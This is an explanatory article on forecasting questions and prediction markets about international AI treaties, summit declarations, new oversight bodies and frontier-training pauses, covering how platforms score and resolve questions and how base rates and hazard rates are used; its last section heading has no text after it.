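# Long-dated forecasts of international AI treaties, summit declarations and development pauses

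## What is being forecast, and how the platforms work

Forecasts of international AI policy estimate the probability that governments will take some step on artificial intelligence by a stated date. People make them in public on forecasting websites and on prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. For example, in November 2021 the forecasting website Metaculus posted a question on whether China would publicly affirm by 2024 that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The forecast stood at 1% when the question resolved No at the end of 2023. China made the affirmation less than a year later.

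Most forecasting questions about international AI treaties, summit declarations and development pauses are long-dated, meaning that the deadline is a year or more after the question opens. Binding agreements create obligations under international law for the states that consent to them. Signing a treaty usually doesn't bind a state until it also ratifies, or formally accepts, the treaty, so a question about signing and a question about ratification can have different outcomes. Summit declarations are joint political statements that create no legal obligation, and forecasters mostly try to predict which governments will sign them. Other questions ask what the United States and China will commit to, either together or in parallel.

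The remaining family of questions covers pauses on frontier training, which is the training of AI models at or beyond the current highest level of capability. In a government-mandated pause, a state orders the halt and can enforce it, while in a voluntary pause, an AI company decides to stop by itself. If a company chose to stop for two weeks, that would not count toward a question about government-mandated pauses.

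The events that forecasters have had to work from include these:

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the strongest models.
- **November 2023:** At the first AI safety summit, in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union agree to the Bletchley Declaration. The United States and China are both among them.
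- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold government talks on AI in Geneva. Seoul hosts the second summit.
- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens the first binding international treaty on AI for signature.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **February 2025:** The Paris summit produces a declaration that the United States and Britain decline to sign.
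- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly sets up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it.
- **February 2026:** New Delhi hosts the fourth summit in the series.

Forecasters have few past international AI agreements to work from. They would normally start with the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. There is a long record of hurricanes to count, but only about one binding AI treaty and a handful of summit declarations.

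These events are also slow. The Council of Europe's drafting committee first met in April 2022, and states could not sign the treaty until about two and a half years later. A question written at the start, asking whether the treaty would open for signature within two years, would have resolved No even though the negotiation was going fine.

A few governments, and sometimes a few people inside them, decide these outcomes, so one election can turn a signatory into a holdout. The outcomes are also correlated. If relations between Washington and Beijing worsen, a joint statement, a shared treaty and a coordinated pause all become less likely. Twenty questions that resolve No for that one reason are much weaker evidence about a forecaster's skill than twenty unrelated ones, though both sets look the same on a scoreboard.

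### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters express how likely they think an event is as a probability between 0 and 1 (0% and 100%). A single outcome rarely proves a forecast right or wrong. If an event happens after a 10% forecast, the forecaster may have been mistaken, or this may have been the one time in ten. So people judge forecasters over many questions. Forecasters are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower scores are better.

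Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten questions and one of the ten events happens. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on that set. Each of the nine No outcomes has a Brier score of 0.1² = 0.01, the single Yes has a score of 0.9² = 0.81, and the average is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. Answering 50% every time would average 0.25. Answering 1% every time would average about 0.098, slightly worse than 0.09, but ten questions are far too few to separate the 1% and 10% forecasters with any confidence. Metaculus reports an average of 0.108 for its community's forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021, across all topics.

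The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. Many reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that sets a forecaster's score equal to the probability they put on whatever happened. Under that rule, a forecaster asked whether a fair die will land on six would score higher on average by answering 5% than by giving the true probability of 17%. Forecasters could also raise their average scores on other rare events by understating the probability.

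Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also proper and penalizes overconfidence more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 points if the event happens and loses a further 2.3 if it doesn't.

### From a question to a verdict

Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules that determine whether it resolves Yes or No. These can differ from the headline in odd ways. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets in the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. The criteria also covered a leader who was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", so under a strained reading, being stuck in an elevator for half an hour might have counted. Platforms differ considerably in who writes the criteria and who interprets them.

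On Metaculus, any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators pick the best proposals and edit them, and staff write many questions themselves. One of the site's two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Forecasters stake nothing and can revise or withdraw their probabilities until the question closes. The site combines these probabilities into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the site's own simplified example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. If the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. The site hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones.

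Metaculus scores a forecast for as long as it stands. A long-running question such as "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve early only as Yes. If scoring stopped on the day the event happened, a forecaster could gain points by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast as the deadline approached. Metaculus prevents this by counting the days between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zeros in the average.

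Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the resolution criteria if these conflict with the background text. Besides Yes or No, they can resolve a question as Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Neither result counts toward anyone's score. A user who disagrees can flag the administrators in a comment, and they sometimes re-resolve a question after finding an error, but they ask for stronger evidence if nobody raised the flaw while the question was open. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance, made up of one or more people with authority to decide.

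Metaculus acknowledges that resolution criteria are harder to write for more distant events, and that a heavy burden of proof makes a question more likely to resolve No. Both points are quite relevant to treaty questions, where a forecaster may predict the politics correctly and still score badly because of how the criteria were worded.

Anyone can create a market on Manifold, and its creator writes the criteria and later picks the outcome, using personal judgment if they wish. According to Manifold, new users get 1,000 units of a play currency, mana, which they can't convert to cash. Traders set the price by buying and selling shares that pay 1 mana if correct, so a price of 0.30 mana corresponds to a 30% probability. Creators can extend a closing date and can resolve a market to a percentage instead of Yes or No. Users take disputes to the site's moderators, who can overturn a resolution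 but describe doing so as exceptional. Only moderators or staff can cancel a market and return the mana. Someone can therefore post a question about an obscure AI treaty in minutes, but the question's quality depends heavily on its creator.

Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. A winning contract on either pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so traders often read the market price as a probability. The two platforms differ mainly in who settles the bet.

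Polymarket's staff write the rules for each market, which name a source for the outcome, an end date and a treatment of edge cases. On the main international site, staff do not then declare the winner. As of November 2026, Polymarket describes the procedure like this:

1. Anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands.
2. A challenger who posts an equal bond forces a second proposal.
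3. If somebody disputes that one too, holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency, debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours.

Polymarket may clarify a question after trading begins but may not change its fundamental meaning. OpenZeppelin's code review, *UMA OOReporter Audit*, describes newer Polymarket contracts that keep the propose-and-dispute design and add a layer of administrative control.

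*How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, an April 2026 trade-press guide by Shepstone, reports that about 98.5% of markets never reach a vote. When one does, votes count in proportion to tokens held, and voters in the minority can lose some of their stake. In principle, this risk encourages voters to choose the true answer, because each expects the others to choose it. It also encourages them to follow clarifications from Polymarket's staff, and Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of voters overruling one. On Polymarket's separate US site, the markets team decides outcomes without a vote.

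Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, runs the whole process itself. Users can suggest topics, and Kalshi's markets team reviews detailed proposals, according to its *Market FAQs*. The company writes the contract terms, names the source of the result and files the terms with the regulator. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, "Kalshi determines the market's outcome" from those terms and that source. Traders can ask for a settlement but can't compel one. The board's Outcome Review Committee can make a binding decision in a disputed case, but Shepstone found no independent appeal. The terms of one contract let Kalshi start a review "at its sole discretion". If the company finds an outcome impossible to determine, it can settle at the last traded price.

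Polymarket has already had disputes over agreements between states, and these are probably the best guide to what a contested AI treaty question would look like. In March 2025, a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April resolved Yes, although nobody had confirmed a deal. Shepstone points to a single holder who cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Astral Codex Ten puts more weight on timing. By its account, Yes holders pushed for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away, an employee recommended No with two minutes left, and the company then switched to Yes because the vote was going that way regardless. The column considers this a failure of the system, but attributes the other disputes it covers to genuinely ambiguous rules.

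The larger dispute came in June 2026, over contracts on a US–Iran peace deal. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, while the rules called for a "permanent" end to hostilities. The financial journalist 杨 set out the two readings in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*. No traders argued that nobody had signed anything and that the strait would reopen for only 60 days. Yes traders cited Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who had described the deal as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. Nine crypto wallets held more than half of the tokens that could decide the dispute. The same argument could arise over an AI accord that expires after a year, or one that officials announce before anybody has signed it.

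Two platforms can also settle seemingly identical questions differently. During the February 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage and appeared to mouth lyrics. Polymarket paid $1 to traders who had bet that she would perform. Kalshi's terms excluded dancing without singing, and the company judged the outcome ambiguous, so it paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. A gap between Kalshi and Polymarket prices on an AI agreement may therefore come from differences in contract terms rather than disagreement about what governments will do.

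## Treaty questions and what counts as a binding agreement

Wording matters especially in questions about treaties, because a treaty becomes binding on states in stages and a question writer can pick any of them. Years can pass between stages, and some treaties never get through all of them.

Governments negotiate a treaty's text and adopt it, which fixes the wording without binding anyone. They then open it for signature. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out most of these rules, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't have to carry the treaty out. It accepts that duty by ratifying. In many countries the legislature approves the treaty first, and the government then sends a formal document to the depositary, the state or organization that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty typically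 enters into force once a set number of states have ratified it. The Convention defines a "party" as a state that has agreed to be bound by the treaty and for which the treaty is in force.

For two countries to be party to a treaty, they must ratify it after signing, and it must enter into force. Those steps can take months or never happen. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened in September 1996. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, China has not ratified it either, and it has never entered into force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. A 1995 forecast that both countries would be party to the treaty would have been wrong for decades, even though both signed it within two years. Both countries moved faster on the Paris climate agreement, which they signed in April 2016 and formally joined that September. It was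 in force by November.

The Paris agreement moved quickly partly because President Obama didn't ask the Senate to approve it. In American law, a "treaty" is an agreement approved by two thirds of the senators present. Presidents make most other international commitments as executive agreements, which still bind the country under international law. Under the Vienna Convention, a written agreement between states governed by international law is a treaty "whatever its particular designation". A deal between the United States and China could therefore be a treaty under international law but not under American law. If a forecasting question specifies only "a treaty", whoever resolves it has to choose which definition to use. Two governments can also agree that they become parties to a treaty as soon as they sign it.

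### The US–China questions

Metaculus has at least four questions on an AI agreement between the US and China, and their estimates for the next few years have ranged from 5% to 35%. The broadest, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be ...*, is about whether both governments will sign such a treaty, with separate deadlines of 2030, 2035 and 2040. The 2025 deadline stood at 1% and resolved No. A related question is about being party to such a treaty, and both questions appeared in 2025 on *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects related questions. The June 2026 figures below come from the lists of similar questions beside two other Metaculus questions, *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?* and *US restricts compute before 2026?*. One list shortens a title to "US-China AI Treaty", which is most likely the question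 about signing.

| What must happen | Date of estimate | Community prediction | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, before 2030 | January 2025 | 35% | 19 |
| Same question | Later in 2025 | 26% | 26 |
| Same question | June 2026 | 12% | 31 |
| Both are party to such a treaty in 2030 | 2025 | 16% | 22 |
| Both sign a treaty limiting AGI, before 2030 | June 2026 | 5% | 110 |
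| Both reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | June 2026 | 9% | 144 |

Most of the gap between the 35% forecast on regulating AI and the 5% forecast on limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, comes from the dates of the estimates. The forecast for signing a broad treaty fell from 35% to 12% with no change in the question's title, which accounts for 23 of the 30 points. The other seven points separate two questions with the same deadline, estimated in the same month. Wording can explain at most those seven points, and some of them may come from the different crowds of forecasters.

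The deadline explains none of this gap, but it has a large effect on other estimates. In June 2026 the estimate for signing a broad treaty was 12% before 2030, 36% before 2035 and 45% before 2040. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2035 tripled the estimate, while narrowing the subject from any AI treaty to one that limits AGI cut it by somewhat more than half.

The median of a group this small can also move without anyone changing their forecast. Suppose the seven forecasters who joined between January 2025 and the later count all gave lower probabilities than the original 19. Ignoring the extra weight that Metaculus gives to recent forecasts, the median would drop from the tenth-lowest of the original forecasts to somewhere between the sixth and the seventh. That might be enough to explain the whole fall from 35% to 26%. It probably didn't happen exactly this way, but we can't rule it out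 from the published median alone.

The comparison between signing and being party is cleaner, because both figures come from the same page. It gave 26% for signing before 2030 and 16% for being party in 2030. If the two countries have to sign before they can become parties, a signed treaty has a 16/26 = 0.62 chance of binding both in time. The figures for 2035 were 40% and 25%, which gives 0.63. If slow paperwork were the main obstacle, the second ratio should be clearly higher, since a treaty signed in the 2020s would have had five more years to get through the Senate. Taken literally, the numbers suggest that forecasters expect more than a third of signed treaties to remain unratified, like the test ban. But the two medians come from groups of 26 and 22 people, who may not be the same people, and neither group was asked for the ratio, so it's hard to put much weight on this result. The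 question titles also differ slightly. A treaty must be signed *before* 2030, but the countries must be party to it *in* 2030, which may allow an extra year and would exclude a treaty that one of them had already left.

A treaty limiting AGI would require much more of governments than one that monitors AI development. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the computation used to train AI models. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper estimates that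 training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is already above the proposed limit. To check compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's first article bans superintelligence, and a later one acknowledges a right to conduct "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against facilities that develop it anyway. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that had signed but not ratified such a treaty would not be a party, so the difference between the two Metaculus questions would determine who could keep their data centers.

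Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, which fits an estimate of 5%. But they also propose building up to the full agreement in stages. If an early stage only required governments to report large training runs, it could count as a treaty that monitors AI development without limiting AGI.

The three June 2026 figures are consistent with one another. For example, they fit a forecast that gives 4% to an AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2029, 1% to one signed during 2029, 7% to a milder treaty that only monitors AI development, 5% to a political agreement to limit frontier AI that isn't a treaty, and 83% to none of these. The broad treaty then gets 4 + 1 + 7 = 12%, the AGI-limiting treaty 4 + 1 = 5%, and the agreement on frontier AI 4 + 5 = 9%.

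The forecasts of 12% for the broad question and 5% for the narrow one are consistent but a little hard to reconcile. They leave only 7% for all milder treaties combined, including accords on reporting accidents or sharing test results, which should be far easier to negotiate than a cap on AGI. A forecaster who believed that would put the broad question above 12% or the narrow one below 5%. The most likely explanation is that 31 people answered one question and 110 answered the other.

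An older estimate is surprisingly close to these. At a two-day workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute in 2023, professional forecasters and AI specialists gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring transparency over large training runs. The forecast on the public question was 35% more than a year later, but that question covered a broader event, so the two don't conflict. Only five or six people answered each workshop question on average, and the organizers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience".

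Manifold's versions have even fewer forecasters. *AI Singularity (props)* had ten traders in March 2026 and gave a 6% chance that at least the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research to reduce the risk of extinction. If 6% was right in March for the rest of 2026 and the monthly chance stayed the same, the chance of an agreement before 2029 would be roughly 18% in June, twice what Metaculus forecasters gave it. In *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?*, three traders put 34% on both countries signing an AI development treaty by 2030 that uses special chip features for verification. The description calls this treaty "potentially non-binding". Treaties are binding by definition under the Vienna Convention, so the market is really about any signed text on the subject.

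US–China diplomacy could also succeed without any of these questions resolving Yes. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed that the two governments seek agreements that put some limits on AI development in both countries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue on reducing risk into something like an arms control negotiation. If diplomats follow Brookings' approach and spend three productive years exchanging information about accidents, forecasters who gave low probabilities will look right, even if they expected no cooperation at all.

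### New international bodies

Questions on new institutions get much higher estimates. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative ...* (2023) is about whether states will establish a body before 2030 similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Transformative AI means roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The estimate was 50% in December 2024, with 69 forecasters, and 47% by June 2026, with 87.

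The middle half of the forecasts behind the 50% median ran from 20% to 65%. With a spread that wide among 69 people, the median has a standard error of roughly five points, so the change to 47% means very little. Only six people answered a separate Metaculus version of the question, which also asked them to guess what others would say. Their median forecast was 30%, and they guessed that the crowd's median would be 40%.

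These figures are hard to reconcile with those for a US–China treaty. In June 2026 forecasters put the chance of a new agency at 47%, and the chance that the United States and China would sign any treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 12%. Even if every such treaty came with an agency, at least 35 of the 47 points would have to come from agencies founded without a US–China treaty. An agency wouldn't be much like the IAEA if it inspected frontier AI without the consent of the two countries where companies build most of it. Forecasters may expect the question to resolve yes for a body that is called an agency but has no inspectors. Some minimum standard must apply, though, because the question stayed open after the UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

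The word "established" is also ambiguous. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, states approved its statute in October 1956, and the statute entered into force in July 1957. Either of the last two dates, which are nine months apart, could count as the agency's establishment.

The terms of another market, Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force by May 30*, settle that point explicitly. The market followed a June 2023 Reuters story in which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed an AI watchdog modeled on the IAEA. The body must be in legal force before May 31, 2027, as confirmed by at least two major news organizations, and neither the United States nor China needs to join. With about 20 traders, the price was 64%. This is inconsistent with the Metaculus forecast, since a body that met these terms would almost certainly also satisfy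 the agency question, which runs two and a half years longer. It is barely consistent with Manifold's own copy of the Metaculus question, which traded at 66%. Together, the two Manifold prices imply that if an agency is established before 2030, it will almost certainly be in force by May 2027.

The third institutional question, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be ...*, has a lower threshold because it requires participation from only three of the seven G7 countries (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States). Metaculus lists four key factors for it, and three are about American opposition to AI safety rules or international oversight. Those factors would matter a great deal for a treaty with China, but they matter less here than the list implies, because participation by Britain, France and Canada could be enough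 for a Yes without the United States.

The estimate has changed considerably. In autumn 2025 it was 46% with 34 forecasters, according to a September 2025 Metaculus question that asked people to forecast the estimate itself. It was 35% with 86 forecasters, and 49% with 90 in June 2026. If the number of forecasters only grew, the estimate rose 14 points while just four people joined. Existing forecasters must have changed their minds, or the recent forecasts, which Metaculus weights more heavily, must have been unusually high. Quoting only the 35% or only the 49% makes the crowd's view look more settled than it is.

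Manifold's market on the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) requires ratification, unlike most of the other questions. The forecaster Tolga Bilge developed the draft treaty with others. Manifund's *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC)*, a funding application for the project, describes provisions to ban large training runs and dismantle large clusters of AI chips. The market, *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, resolves Yes if at least one sovereign state ratifies the treaty and deposits its ratification document by the end of 2030. Signing isn't enough, and the treaty doesn't have to enter into force.

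The hard part of the question comes before ratification, because governments must first negotiate a treaty, adopt it and name a depositary. After that, one ratification is enough, and a microstate with no data centers could provide it. The market's creator allows for amendments and, when a user asked about treaties from other sources, replied that any treaty would count if it set up a joint safety laboratory and an international commission and banned large training runs outside the laboratory's remit. A weaker treaty would not count. The funding application lists a related risk to the whole project, that pushing for an early treaty could produce a much weaker one and make a strong one harder to get. If that happened, the market would resolve No even though there were more AI treaties than before. A moratorium market on Manifold, at 23% by the end of 2033, is similar because it excludes voluntary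 guidelines.

### The Council of Europe convention as a test case

The one binding AI treaty that already exists is a test case for these questions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It had ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

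The convention was signed on the day it opened, but it enters into force only three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. A fifth ratification on March 10, for instance, would bring it into force on July 1. A year after the convention opened, no signatory had ratified it, so a question on being party to it would still have been open, although a question on signature would have resolved Yes on the first day.

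The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It does not cover national defense, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Each party must address risks from private companies but may choose how. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticizes the core terms as vague and left to signatories to interpret. It also notes that China, Russia and India did not take part.

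Here is how the convention would probably fare under the questions above.

| Question | Would the convention count? |
|---|---|
| Signed by the United States and China | No. Only the United States has signed, and it's debatable whether the text "controls or monitors AI development" |
| United States and China both party | No, unless both join and it is in force |
| Treaty limiting AGI | No. It sets no limit on what AI systems can do |
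| Agreement to limit frontier AI development | No, for the same reason |
| Agency like the IAEA | Almost certainly not. Its parties meet in a conference and have no inspectors |
| New AI safety organization with three G7 members | Probably not, but someone could argue for it |
| TAISC ratification | No. It has no laboratory, no commission and no ban on training runs |

The first row has an edge case involving accession, a way of joining a treaty that has the same legal effect as ratification but requires no signature. The convention is open for signature only to Council of Europe members, the European Union and the other states that took part in the drafting. China did not take part, so it could join only by accession, if invited, once the convention was in force. If the United States ratified and China acceded, both would be party to an AI treaty that China had never signed. The question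 on being party could then resolve Yes and the question on signing No, the reverse of the expected pattern, and the 0.62 ratio would not hold. The scenario is far-fetched, but a question writer can cover it by writing "sign or otherwise consent to".

The G7 row is more likely to matter. When the convention enters into force, its parties will hold a regular Conference of the Parties to exchange information and make recommendations. Britain, Canada and Japan have signed it, and if all three ratified in time, the conference would have three G7 members. A Metaculus administrator would probably still resolve the question as No, because the conference would be a meeting under a human rights treaty rather than an organization focused on AI safety. Someone hoping for a Yes could argue that it is a new international organization, and on Polymarket that dispute could plausibly end in a vote.

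### Autonomous weapons and the proposals of November 2026

In July 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude, by 2026, a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and can't comply with the laws of war. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks on such weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Such votes aren't binding, and the main negotiations take place in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That group works by consensus, so any one military power can block an agreement.

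The group's assignment is to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether the instrument will be binding. Even if the group did everything asked of it, there would still be no treaty to sign. Meeting the 2026 target therefore depended on a further negotiation that the experts had no mandate to conduct. A forecaster who read only the target and the lopsided vote could easily have estimated far too high a probability of meeting it.

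On November 23, 2026, Guterres set another deadline, asking countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). "Framework" could mean a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of principles. Only a treaty would be a binding agreement, but a resolution might create a body that could be called an agency.

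The IAEA's statute came about two years and ten months after Eisenhower's speech and entered into force about three years and eight months after it. If governments followed the same path from this call, counting from November 2026, an AI agency's statute would come in the fall of 2029 and enter into force in the summer of 2030. The Metaculus agency question closes between those two dates, so the timing would be very tight.

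A week after Guterres' call, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike Guterres' call, it has a host government with a year of scheduled meetings at which to negotiate. China, the United States and the other G7 countries will take part in those meetings.

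The G20 normally produces declarations, however, and nothing on the British list would limit frontier training. A successful compact would therefore not change the odds on the question about an AGI-limiting treaty, and probably not on the one about limiting frontier AI either. It could raise the odds of a new organization with three G7 members, since governments that promise independent checks may decide they need a body to carry them out. A compact in late 2027 would leave about a year to found one before the 2029 deadline.

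Guterres backed an AI watchdog in 2023 and none had appeared three years later, so another call from the same office is weak evidence that the new organization will form. Burnham's plan is somewhat stronger evidence. If a forecaster judges that such a plan is 1.3 times as likely in a world where the organization goes on to form as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 0.96 to 1.25, which moves the probability from 49% in June 2026 to about 56%. If the plan were equally informative about an AGI-limiting treaty, the probability of that treaty would rise from 5% to only about 6.4%, and even that seems too high given what the British have proposed.

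## Estimating the chance of a rare event years ahead

The United States and China have never signed an AI treaty, so forecasters can't count how often it happens. Instead, they work out how often, or how quickly, similar events happened in the past. Choosing these events, called the comparison class, takes most of the effort.

The choice of reference class can change the base rate tenfold. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidate countries was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three did: India, Pakistan and North Korea. That is a base rate of 14% among the candidates, but 1.5% among the world's 200 or so states. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) explains that countries like Iceland and Fiji were left out because they were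 extremely unlikely to build a bomb. That is sensible, but it means the 14% already depends on a forecast of which countries might build one.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) names START, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as perhaps the closest comparison for such a deal. The two governments opened talks in 1982, signed the treaty in 1991 and brought it into force in 1994. A later treaty, New START, took about a year to negotiate and ten months to enter into force. The earlier SALT II talks ran from 1972 to 1979, according to Global Zero's *From SALT to START*, and that treaty never entered into force. So even negotiations between Washington and Moscow over the same kind of weapon ranged from about one year to nine.

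In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, combined five reference classes to estimate how long it would take the United States and China to agree on rules for large training runs.

| Comparison class | What the clock measures | Mean years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms control between Washington and Moscow | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% |
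| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer states | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% |
| Those that concern security and that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to four, mainly because frightened governments would probably hurry. Without the inspection agreements, the average would be 3.3 years. Those agreements are timed to entry into force, while the others are timed only to signature. Entry into force can come years after signature. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997.

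The two multilateral classes use data from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), which covers 168 negotiations. When an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, security negotiations lasted longer and other negotiations were shorter. If this pattern holds for AI, talks that begin with a proposal from the UN Secretary-General could be slower if governments treat AI as a security matter and faster otherwise.

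All of these figures come from negotiations that succeeded, which is a serious gap. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) fits a statistical model to 88 regional trade agreements and finds that talks last longer when more countries take part. The paper opens with the Doha round of world trade talks, which had dragged on for over a decade without an agreement, but a dataset of finished agreements excludes negotiations like that. Guest looked hard for data on what share of proposed agreements governments conclude and found none. Treaty durations therefore help a forecaster estimate how long governments will take to sign an agreement if they do sign one, but not the chance that they will.

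### Turning a waiting time into a probability

To get from a waiting time to a probability, forecasters can use the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose this rate is λ and never changes. Cut each year into n short slices, so that the chance of the event in any one slice is about λ/n. The event fails to happen in T years only if it fails to happen in all nT slices, and the chance of that is (1 − λ/n)^(nT). As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−λT). The chance that the event does happen within T years is therefore

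P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Solving for λ gives λ = −ln(1 − P)/T, which converts a published forecast back into a hazard rate.

Tetlock and colleagues compound the risk once a year using P = 1 − (1 − f)^T, where f is the chance of the event in a single year and P is the chance that it happens at least once in T years. With a 1% yearly chance, the chance of nuclear war over a century is 63.4%. People often take shortcuts, either adding the yearly chances to get 100% or averaging them to get 1%. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly risk accumulates.

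The simplest way to estimate λ from history is to divide one by the average wait. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on why governments and firms fail to coordinate, gives dates for chemical and nuclear weapons that show how the choice of comparison class changes the estimate.

| Wait | Years | Hazard rate | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's average for successful negotiations | 4.5 | 22% | 67% |
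| First large-scale chemical attack to a ban on use (1915–1925) | 10 | 10% | 39% |
| First nuclear attack to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1945–1968) | 23 | 4.3% | 20% |
| First large-scale chemical attack to the Chemical Weapons Convention (1915–1993) | 78 | 1.3% | 6% |

A forecaster could use these four estimates to defend any probability from 6% to 67%. The 67% can be set aside for now because it assumes that the two governments are already negotiating and will succeed. The other three each depend on how long one treaty took to arrive, which is very weak evidence of the underlying rate. If the true hazard rate were 4.3% a year, there would be a 20% chance of a treaty within five years and an 11% chance of waiting more than 50.

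It's also unclear what date to count from for AI. For chemical and nuclear weapons, the count starts with their first use in war, which governments could learn from. *The Tragedy of Productivity* assumes that rules for transformative AI would have to be in place before anyone deploys it, and conjectures that governments will have less time than in the historical cases. Even if that's right, they won't necessarily agree faster.

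### Applying the formula to the US–China treaty forecast

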